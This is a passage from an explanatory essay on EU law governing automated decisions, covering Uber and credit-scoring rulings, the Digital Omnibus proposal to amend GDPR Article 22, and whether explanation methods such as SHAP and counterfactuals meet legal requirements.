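An interview is good evidence that somebody paid attention to the person, but the Uber case should not be read to mean that an interview alone makes a review real. An interview can be an empty formality if the interviewer has no power to change the result. The unanimity rule had the opposite weakness because, although it looks demanding, two employees who agreed with the software every time would satisfy it.

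Better evidence would show what information reviewers have that the software lacks, how long they spend on a case and how often they depart from its result. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises the rulings, notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Krakow team spoke to a driver after an initial block and then based its decision on that conversation. The EU's data protection authorities already required that a reviewer have the authority to change a result, and Mike concludes from national cases that the reviewer also needs criteria for interpreting the output.

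The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after winning in court. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000. That is 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day. The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent them more information about the human review but none about the automated part.

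In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The French authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human involvement in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

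The foundation WIE International has also brought a claim against Uber that depends on Article 22 being a prohibition. The 2023 rulings entitled drivers to learn how Uber sets their pay and allocates rides. The foundation argues that automating those decisions is itself unlawful.

### A doctor's alert and a caseworker's ranking

The formal answer in SCHUFA mentions only a credit agency, a score about future payments and a contract. Read literally, it does not cover hospitals or welfare offices, but the reasoning is much more general. Noguera expected that reasoning to affect health, insurance, housing and employment, and it has already been applied outside credit in litigation over an Austrian model that sorts jobseekers.

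Suppose hospital software warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor starts treatment. The alert evaluates the patient's health, which makes it profiling, and the treatment matters a great deal to the patient. If doctors act on almost every alert, their reliance on it looks much like the bank's reliance on the credit score.

But a high rate of agreement does not show that doctors rely on the software. Suppose they treat 95 of every 100 patients it flags. If their own examinations would have led them to treat 93 of those patients anyway, the alert changed very little, but if they would otherwise have treated 40, it changed a lot. The Court of Justice relied on a rate of this kind, refusals in "almost all cases", which is a poor test when the human has good independent evidence, as a doctor who examines the patient usually does.

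The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker here if the hospital runs the software itself and knows how it works, but stronger if an outside company calculates the score and keeps the method secret.

If staff examine only the patients whom the software flags, a patient who isn't flagged may have a stronger claim under Article 22 than one who is, because nobody exercises any judgment about the unflagged patient. But leaving a patient's care unchanged is arguably not a decision. Mike thinks that not being selected on one occasion is not a significant effect, while a flag or a lower rank is one if it changes someone's standing in a system, and so their future access to opportunities. On that view, a single missing alert would probably fall outside Article 22, but a lasting "low risk" label that kept a patient out of a clinic could fall within it.

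Courts have a practical reason to be careful about treating a clinical alert as a decision. Alerts use health data, so Article 22(4) would then allow them only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the hospital would have to rely on such a law.

A caseworker might have 1,000 benefit files ranked by risk of fraud and time to investigate 50. If she starts at the top, the ranking alone determines whom she investigates. The argument for applying SCHUFA is that her later work, however careful, does not affect that selection. The argument against is that an investigation may lead to no action, and that she gathers her own evidence before anybody loses a benefit.

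The effect of selection on people should decide most such cases. If the office stops payments while it investigates, the case for Article 22 is strong, because the ranking immediately affects someone's income, much like Uber's suspensions. The case is weak if the selected people only receive a letter asking for a payslip. Repetition can matter too. The Amsterdam court looked at Uber's automated pricing "taken as a whole", because many small decisions together set a driver's income, and Mike argues for treating a series of automated steps cumulatively. A claimant whom the same model selects every year could make a similar argument about the investigations.

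### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would drop the phrase "right not to be subject" to an automated decision. Instead, it would allow fully automated decisions with significant effects only in the three cases that are already exceptions. It would also add that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

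The new opening can be defended as a plainer statement of the Court's holding in SCHUFA that automated decisions are unlawful outside the three cases. The addition about contracts deals with a real difficulty for online lenders. A human can always decide a loan application, so on a strict reading automation is never "necessary" and these lenders cannot rely on the contract exception. Supporters of reform also complain about the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames regulators' "maximalist readings" for making the omnibus necessary, and criticises the Council for leaving regulators even more room to interpret the law.

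The EU's data protection authorities objected in Joint Opinion 2/2026. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, also describes the change as weakening a key safeguard. The addition about contracts is the more worrying part, because "necessary" would exclude very little if it no longer mattered whether a human could make the decision. A bank could automate refusals just to save on staff. Lawmakers could solve the online lender's problem more narrowly, for example by accepting automation where the service depends on a speed that human staff cannot match. Dropping the word "right" might change little in practice, but it would give companies a reason to reopen questions that the Court has settled.

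Neither change would remove the "draws strongly" test, since the Commission's text still depends on the words "decision" and "solely".

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, soon moved away from the Commission's version. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The presidency circulated another revision, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in May. The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The mandate keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

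The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so negotiations with the Council could not yet begin. If the Council's October mandate follows the first draft on Article 22, the Commission's wording will need Parliament's support to remain in the final text.

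## The Dun and Bradstreet case: what an explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result. Her dispute with the agency, now called Dun and Bradstreet Austria, led to the Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on what Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to learn.

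### From a phone contract to Luxembourg

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. The court ruled against the agency on 23 October 2019. The agency had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had forecast her behaviour.

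The ruling became final, but CK still did not get her explanation. She applied to the city council of Vienna, which enforces such rulings. The council refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing since the ruling. CK then challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency must do and appointed an expert to help.

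The Vienna court also doubted that the agency's information was true. The score CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that CK could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access is useless if people can't check what a company tells them, because any company could send false information. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if the company claims trade secrecy.

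### How the Court arrived at a right to an explanation

The Court began by comparing translations of "meaningful". Scholars on both sides of the earlier dispute had also done this, each citing the versions that suited them, but the Court treated the different meanings as complementary and took all of them into account. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian text uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts use words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value.

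The Court discussed "logic involved" more briefly, finding the phrase broad enough to cover many kinds of logic. The Czech version of the GDPR refers to procedure here, and the Polish version refers to principles. Drawing on both, the Court read Article 15(1)(h) as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data automatically to obtain a specific result. The Court also had other arguments for this definition besides these two of the 24 language versions, which would be weak support on their own.

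Article 12(1) requires controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, and the Court applied this requirement to explanations of automated decisions. A controller can therefore fail to explain a decision adequately by leaving out relevant information or by including it in detail that the person can't follow.

The Court relied most on the purpose of the right of access. People need access to their data so that they can correct or erase it, object to its use or claim compensation. The Court held that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people put their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows, and they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons. Brkan had made the same argument from the right to contest in 2018. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court agreed with its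 Advocate General, Richard de la Tour (2024), that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their case.

The Court also relied on recital 71, which it read as promising an explanation of the automated decision itself. Its paraphrase of the recital left out the words "after such assessment", which may refer to a human review. The Court's reading helps people like CK much more, but the Court gave no reasons for it.

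In its final form, the right is to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A general description of credit scoring, even an accurate one, is therefore not enough, because it doesn't tell CK what the agency did with her data. If the Vienna court establishes that the real profile differed from what the agency told CK, the agency must also explain how it arrived at the real one. If the agency never sent her that profile, she can get it through her ordinary right of access to her data.

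CK can check whether the data about her are correct. The Vienna court had suggested that an explanation must also contain enough for her to prove that it is true, but the Court of Justice did not hold this.

### What is too little, and what may be enough

A controller can't satisfy Article 15(1)(h) just by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex its system is, the controller must still enable the person to understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is missing from that passage in the English judgment. The addition seems right, because a list of the data used wouldn't explain the procedure.

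The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, overstates the ruling by presenting this explanation as mandatory, when the Court left the choice to the national judges.

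The Vienna expert had drawn up a much more technical list, which the Court did not go through item by item. Its reasoning gives these answers:

| What the expert wanted the agency to disclose | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| The data about CK that went into the calculation | She must be able to understand which data the agency used |
| The mathematical formula | A complex formula is not enough, and the controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
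| The value CK received for each factor | Open, though it may help to explain her result |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | Open |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | The authority or court decides, if the list contains other people's data or trade secrets |

### Trade secrets

Under section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret of the controller or a third party. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to protect it. A credit agency's formula can easily meet that definition, so the rule could have left people like CK with no explanation.

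The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit what she learns, but held that the agency cannot set the limit itself. A controller that claims information is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Where possible, the authority or court should choose a way of informing her that does not reveal the secret, and the result must not be a refusal to give her any information.

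A blanket exclusion fails this test because it fixes the result in advance, while EU law requires case-by-case balancing here. The Court had already held in SCHUFA that a member state cannot definitively prescribe the result of such balancing.

The Austrian Federal Administrative Court soon applied the new procedure. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency claimed secrecy in a case that began with a 2018 complaint. The court repeatedly asked for the material but never received it, so on 28 May 2025 it rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The agency had earlier said it had no specific score for the complainant, but two scores it had sent to other companies emerged during the case.

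According to the blog post, the ruling is a welcome first step, but consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data. The Court also did not say when a controller must submit its trade secrets. If it has to do so only after a complaint, most people will never benefit, because they will accept the first refusal.

### Two answers to the loan applicant

Suppose the woman whom the invented bank refused now asks for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The bank might write:

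> We assessed your application using a recognised statistical method that gives equal weight to your payment history and your employment. Our method is a trade secret, so we cannot provide further details.

This explanation fails because she learns two categories of data but not what the bank recorded about her or how it used those records to reach a refusal. She could not spot a wrongly recorded missed payment, for instance. She learns no more from "equal weight" than CK did. The bank also treats its claim to secrecy as settled, when only an authority or court can decide it. Enclosing the formula would not help most customers, although the Court objected to complex formulas and this one contains only three numbers.

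A better answer would be:

> Our software refused your application automatically. It used two facts: you missed two payments in the past two years, and you have been in your job for one year. From these it estimated a 13% risk that you would not repay the loan. We refuse applications above 10%. Missed payments raise the estimate and time in a job lowers it. With one missed payment, your estimate would have been about 6%. With two missed payments but two years in your job, it would have been about 8%. In either case we would have approved the loan. If our information is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

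This explanation plausibly passes because the applicant can check both facts, see how each affected her result and decide whether to contest it, without any mathematics. The bank includes its 10% limit because the limit was part of the procedure that led to the refusal.

The better answer also reveals more than it seems to, because someone who knew the general form of the bank's formula could work out its three numbers fairly closely from the three percentages. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct from one letter, but a competitor could collect many letters. Secrecy can therefore be a real concern even when a controller does not disclose its formula.

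### How national courts and regulators applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded within two weeks of the judgment with a circular to credit agencies dated 11 March. It told them to expect a high standard for explanations. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's own case. The authority also reminded the agencies that it could fine them for breaching the duty to explain.

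A German court then turned the Court of Justice's suggestion about changed data into a detailed order. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied for small consumer loans from successive banks, all of which refused her. On 29 April the court ordered the credit agency to tell her, for each score it had sent to those banks, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to group them and give the score without the whole group. The court also awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness, although it thought she might well have been refused anyway.

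The Bayreuth judges chose this method because it shows people what to avoid in future, whereas a formula would be useless to them and might interest competitors. They did not think the method would let anyone rebuild the agency's system, and they suspected that the agency's market position depended more on the many businesses that send it data. The agency had already announced that it would provide similar information in future cases.

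However, leaving an item out is not quite the same as changing it. If the invented bank leaves out the missed payments, the applicant's estimate falls to about 3%. If it leaves out her year in the job, the estimate rises to about 20%, but only because the formula then uses zero for her time there. A bank that replaced the missing figure with its customers' average would get a different estimate. The court did not specify which method the agency should use.

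The Datenschutzbehörde went further in September 2025, in a case against the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. A man had applied to the supplier online through an agent. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people check them all. When the man asked for an explanation, the supplier named his credit score as the reason and referred him to the credit agency's information.

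The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide an explanation that met four requirements:

- It must disclose which specific personal data and which mathematical and statistical principles produced the score.
- It must show how important each input was and how it affected the result.
- It must describe how the score could affect whether he gets, keeps or loses a contract.
- An average person must be able to understand it and find it easily.

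The second requirement goes further than the Court's suggestion, because a company can say that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result without explaining how important every input was. The supplier must meet all four requirements, although it only bought the score. It will have to get the information from KSV1870, which may do more to make scoring transparent than requests from individual customers, since agencies depend on their clients' business.

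### When a person can demand the explanation

Before people can use this right, they may have to show that a score determined what happened to them. German courts disagree about how much proof this requires. Because lenders pay for scores, LG Bayreuth presumed that they rely on them and left it to the scoring agency to show otherwise. The claimant only had to show that a lender had refused her a specific deal.

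The higher regional court in Nuremberg held that a man challenging his credit score had to prove that the score drove the lender's decision. It did so in a notice of 24 June that it intended to dismiss his appeal, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It reasoned that agencies know no more than applicants about how lenders decide, and that lenders also look at income and known payment defaults. Munich's higher regional court also required a decision that rested on the score when a claimant sought to have the scoring stopped, in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025).

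The Nuremberg judges' reasoning was sound on the facts of their case, since two of the lenders had apparently received the man's recorded defaults but no score. As a general rule, it would be harsh on applicants, because only the lender knows how much the score mattered, and applicants often want an explanation to find that out. An applicant can ask the lender, which is itself bound by Article 22, but she will learn little if the lender denies having made an automated decision.

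Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has also narrowed the right. On 11 June 2026 it annulled a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had found that a bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice, but it had not established whether this had happened to him. The Supreme Administrative Court held that Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision under Article 22, not just the possibility of one, and described its case law on this point as settled.

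The Court of Justice has not decided whether the right extends to decisions that are only partly automated. Its answer in CK's case concerned decisions under Article 22(1), and it did not interpret the words "at least in those cases". The Datenschutzbehörde, the Austrian authority, said only in its circular that the ruling applied "at any rate" to solely automated decisions. It had granted a request about a partly automated decision in 2020, but would find it hard to do so again under the case law of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

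The words "at least" add little under the narrow reading. Companies rarely need legal permission to explain more than they must, so the words would add little even if they were meant to invite controllers to do so. However, the purpose that the Court relied on supports the narrow reading, because the right to contest in Article 22(3) applies only to solely automated decisions. People affected by other decisions still have a general right to check that a controller is using their data correctly and lawfully, and a future claimant could argue that this right also sometimes requires an explanation.

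## Whether explanation methods can deliver what the law asks

Since the Dun and Bradstreet ruling, a controller has had to explain to the person whose data it used, in terms an ordinary person can follow, the procedure it actually applied. This mostly takes clear writing if the procedure is a short formula, but with a model that has hundreds of inputs, the controller first has to find out why the model produced its result. It can avoid this step by using an interpretable model, which people can follow by reading it. Otherwise it needs a post-hoc method. The two best known are Shapley values, which divide the result among the inputs, and counterfactual search, which looks for a change in the data that would have reversed the result.

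### Reading the model

The invented bank's formula is an interpretable model, as are a points table and a short list of if-then rules. With such a model, the bank still has to put the reason for a decision into words, but it can read that reason directly from the model instead of relying on a second method that might misdescribe it.

### Dividing the result with Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide what a group earns together fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to predictions under the name SHAP. The features (the facts a model uses) take the place of the group's members, and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. The calculation has three steps:

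1. Start from a baseline prediction that uses none of the applicant's own data.
2. Put in her features one at a time, and note how much each one changes the prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes for each feature.

As a formula, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, |F| is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain *i*. v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

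Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among a model's features has three desirable properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its effect in the model grows. But the proof assumes a way of handling missing features has already been chosen. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the software fills them in, often with other people's data, and the theorem does not determine whose data to use.

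### Searching for a change that reverses the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the other method, counterfactual explanations, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Two of them had just argued that the GDPR contains no right to have a decision explained, but they suggested that controllers could still help people by giving them these explanations.

To find such an explanation, a computer looks for altered data x′ that solve

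min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the result she wanted. The first term is large when the altered data miss that result, and the second is large when they differ a lot from the real data. The computer raises λ until the result is close enough to y′. For the distance, the paper suggests

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

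where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on feature *k*. A change therefore counts for less if people vary widely on that feature. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a simpler distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are impossible. With the distance above, it left the earlier grades unchanged. For Black students, it changed the exam score and also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. It never changed race for white students,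 although the same network had made their predictions. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### One refusal and several correct reasons

Suppose the invented bank adopts a new model with two yes-or-no features:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has past arrears and B is 1 if she has a short address history; otherwise each is 0. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The last term counts only when both are present, so an applicant with both scores 0.70 and the bank refuses her. An applicant with only arrears scores 0.30, one with only a short address history scores 0.20, and one with neither scores 0.10, so all three would get the loan.

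To calculate Shapley values, the bank has to compare her with somebody, say a person with neither problem. Adding the arrears first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. Adding them second, after the address history, raises it from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50. The average is 0.35. The address history adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.60, the difference between her risk of 0.70 and the other person's risk of 0.10.

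Now suppose the bank picks a person who also has a short address history and whose risk is 0.20. Putting in the applicant's address history changes nothing, because it is the same for both people. Putting in her arrears raises the risk by 0.50 in either order.

| Reference person | Their risk | Credit to arrears | Credit to address history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Has a short address history only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
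| Has arrears only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, yet the bank could tell her that the main reason was her arrears, that the only reason was her arrears, or that the only reason was her address history. Requiring the reference person to be someone who got the loan would not help, since all three did. SHAP software often averages over many reference people, but the result then depends on the mix. If half of them had neither problem and half had a short address history, arrears would get 0.425 and the address history 0.125.

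The zero in the second row is especially misleading. The applicant would naturally take it to mean that her address history made no difference, but if she had lived at her address longer, her risk would have been 0.30 and she would have got the loan. She would also have got it without the arrears, which would have put her risk at 0.20. A counterfactual search would find both changes, but the bank still has to decide which to report. It can't use the distance formula to decide, because the formula divides by each feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless people are evenly split on it. The bank must choose other weights, and with equal weights the two changes tie. The applicant needs to hear about the arrears if they were recorded by mistake, but if they are real, it helps her more to know that she could get the loan after staying longer at her address.

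In this small case, the bank could explain its decision better than either method does by telling her that it refuses people who have both problems and accepts everyone else. That sentence describes every decision the model can lead to. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are over a million combinations, and usually no single sentence can describe the decisions for all of them.

### When methods disagree

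Different methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into this. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

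The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, on four datasets and eight models. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for data similar to the person's. For a neural network trained on records of American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on German loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven, but LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to about 25 people, most of whom worked with such methods, and asked which ones they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

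According to the more recent *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, so users should first check whether the methods share settings such as the baseline. The 0.25 and the 0 for the address history differ for this reason. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a bank decide which quantity its customer needs. A customer who receives one explanation will also not know that another was available.

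*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines differences between models rather than between explanation methods. It reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, in which models of different types made matching predictions but their explanations credited different features. This need not be an error, because two models that reach the same refusal in different ways should have different explanations. But a bank that chooses between equally accurate models also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which reasons it will give its customers.

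### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think this freedom matters most when the two sides want different things. A company that builds a diagnostic tool and the doctors who use it mostly share a goal. A bank and the applicant it refused do not, and their argument concerns cases like hers:

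1. An organisation that expects a challenge benefits from an explanation that gives the recipient nothing to challenge.
2. It can choose the method, the settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model.
3. For a complex model there is no uniquely correct explanation that would show the choice to be wrong.
4. So it can pick the explanation that suits it without being caught in an error.

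Their experiments support the second premise. On a standard German loan dataset, a common type of complex model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for that model also worked for a simpler one that made the same decision.

An organisation can also deliberately disguise a biased model. LIME and SHAP work by feeding a model altered versions of a person's data, many of which don't resemble any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that recognised the artificial data and applied a harmless rule to them, while judging real people only by race or gender. In tests on three datasets about crime and credit, they could make the explanations of these models look harmless. An explanation offered as proof of fairness is then, in the words of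 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "evidence only that the explanation was generated". A customer could not tell from the letter that the bank had done this.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This is convincing for discrimination, since an examiner can learn far more from comparing refusal rates for men and women than from reading the letter sent to one person. It is less useful to an applicant who cannot run the model and wants to know whether she was refused the loan because of a wrong entry.

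The third premise is also weaker for counterfactuals than for Shapley values. It is either true or false that the applicant would have got the loan with a longer address history, and an authority can check by running the model once. The bank still controls which true statements she hears, but a court can reduce that control. The court in Bayreuth did so when it ordered a credit agency to give the score recalculated with each item left out in turn. In the two-feature example, such an order would produce both 0.20 and 0.30, and the applicant would see that either problem was enough to tip the decision.

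### Whether the results are usable

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of a refused loan would satisfy the GDPR. The study drew on nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts saw SHAP charts, counterfactuals from the tool DiCE and if-then rules from the tool LORE. Each expert judged one correct refusal and one mistaken one, and they wanted to know much the same things about both.

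They mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would let a customer contest the decision, but they did not think the counterfactuals would show whether it was lawful and fair. They were evenly split on whether SHAP charts of an individual decision would help a customer contest it. The researchers could not declare any of the methods compliant.

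The study is small. It also appeared shortly before the Dun and Bradstreet ruling, so the experts had less guidance than a court would have now. Some of their complaints were about charts, which a bank could replace with plain text. The complaint about lawfulness is harder to address by explaining a single decision.

Plain-text explanations can mislead too. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old whose application a bank rejects because she has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would need $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that the advice still holds now that she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 cannot hurt. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, even if the counterfactual was correct when she received it.

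Shapley values can lead to similar mistakes. In another of their examples, a chart for a heart disease model shows the credit given to age rising as patients get older. Yet for one patient, the predicted risk falls if his age is increased, because this also changes the credit given to his other features. A doctor would wrongly conclude from the chart that his predicted risk would rise.

Günther and colleagues propose a remedy, the "explanation card", which adds the conditions under which an explanation holds. In one example, a refused applicant learns that the advice to save more remains valid as long as she does not open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant may change the result. The researchers suggest that such cards could help organisations meet their duties under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The cards are a real improvement for an applicant who plans to follow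 the advice, but the researchers have not yet tested whether people understand them. For some models, a card can offer only a warning that the explanation supports no useful conclusion.

Language models can easily turn feature scores into explanatory letters, but the content depends on which scores they receive. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines such a system for credit risk. The prompt contained four features for each applicant, which on average accounted for 72.3% of the total SHAP attribution, so it omitted more than a quarter. The choice of explanation method also mattered. LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh, although the two methods shared eight of their top ten features.

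An explanation can leave things out, since the law requires it to be concise. But if an applicant's file contains an error in a part left out of the prompt, even an accurate letter will not help her find it. A bank that uses a language model should therefore also list the data it used, which requires no explanation method.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding these difficulties by using models that don't need a separate explanation. One of her arguments is that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

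Her other main argument is that the complexity often buys nothing. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 items of information. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years in these cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three earlier offences.
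- The person has more than three earlier offences.

Anyone can check how these rules apply to a defendant, see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and object to it. Simplicity also reduces mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Lundberg and Lee give the usual reply, that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say much the same about deep neural networks. Neither paper tests this against carefully built interpretable models in high-stakes uses. Rudin claims only that complex and interpretable models often differ little in accuracy when the data come in tables of meaningful facts, as they do for credit and benefits. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition. Her case is therefore strong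 for a bank or a welfare office and less certain for a hospital that analyses scans.

The more serious problem with requiring interpretable models is feasibility. Rudin concedes that finding the best short set of rules can be computationally very hard and takes people who know the field, whom many organisations don't employ. A company also cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Bordt and colleagues add that such a requirement might hold back innovation, and that they knew of no research on how interpretable models fare when the parties have opposed interests. A bank could, for instance, choose whichever of several readable models looks best on paper. But it would have to make that choice once for all its customers, and an authority could read the model, whereas a post-hoc method lets the bank choose a new explanation for each letter.

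Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The GDPR contains neither. The milder rule seems the better place to start, because it would show the difference in accuracy for each use, where now there is only a general argument. If an opaque credit model were half a percentage point more accurate, a regulator could ask whether that gain justified giving refused applicants reasons that depend on the bank's choice of reference person.

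## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The GDPR mostly lets an organisation choose a model that is hard to explain, then requires it to explain the result. The AI Act starts earlier, with duties for the firm that builds a high-risk system. It also sets duties for the organisation that uses the system and gives the person affected a right to an explanation.

Suppose a firm sells a city a tool for assessing housing benefit claims. The tool, trained on past claims, uses an applicant's bank records, work history and household data to estimate how likely he is to earn more than he declared. If the estimate is high, the tool recommends refusal. A caseworker sees the recommendation, looks at the file and decides. The firm is the provider, the city's welfare office is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person.

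Most of the duties below do not start until 2 December 2027, because lawmakers postponed them in 2026.

### How the tool becomes high-risk

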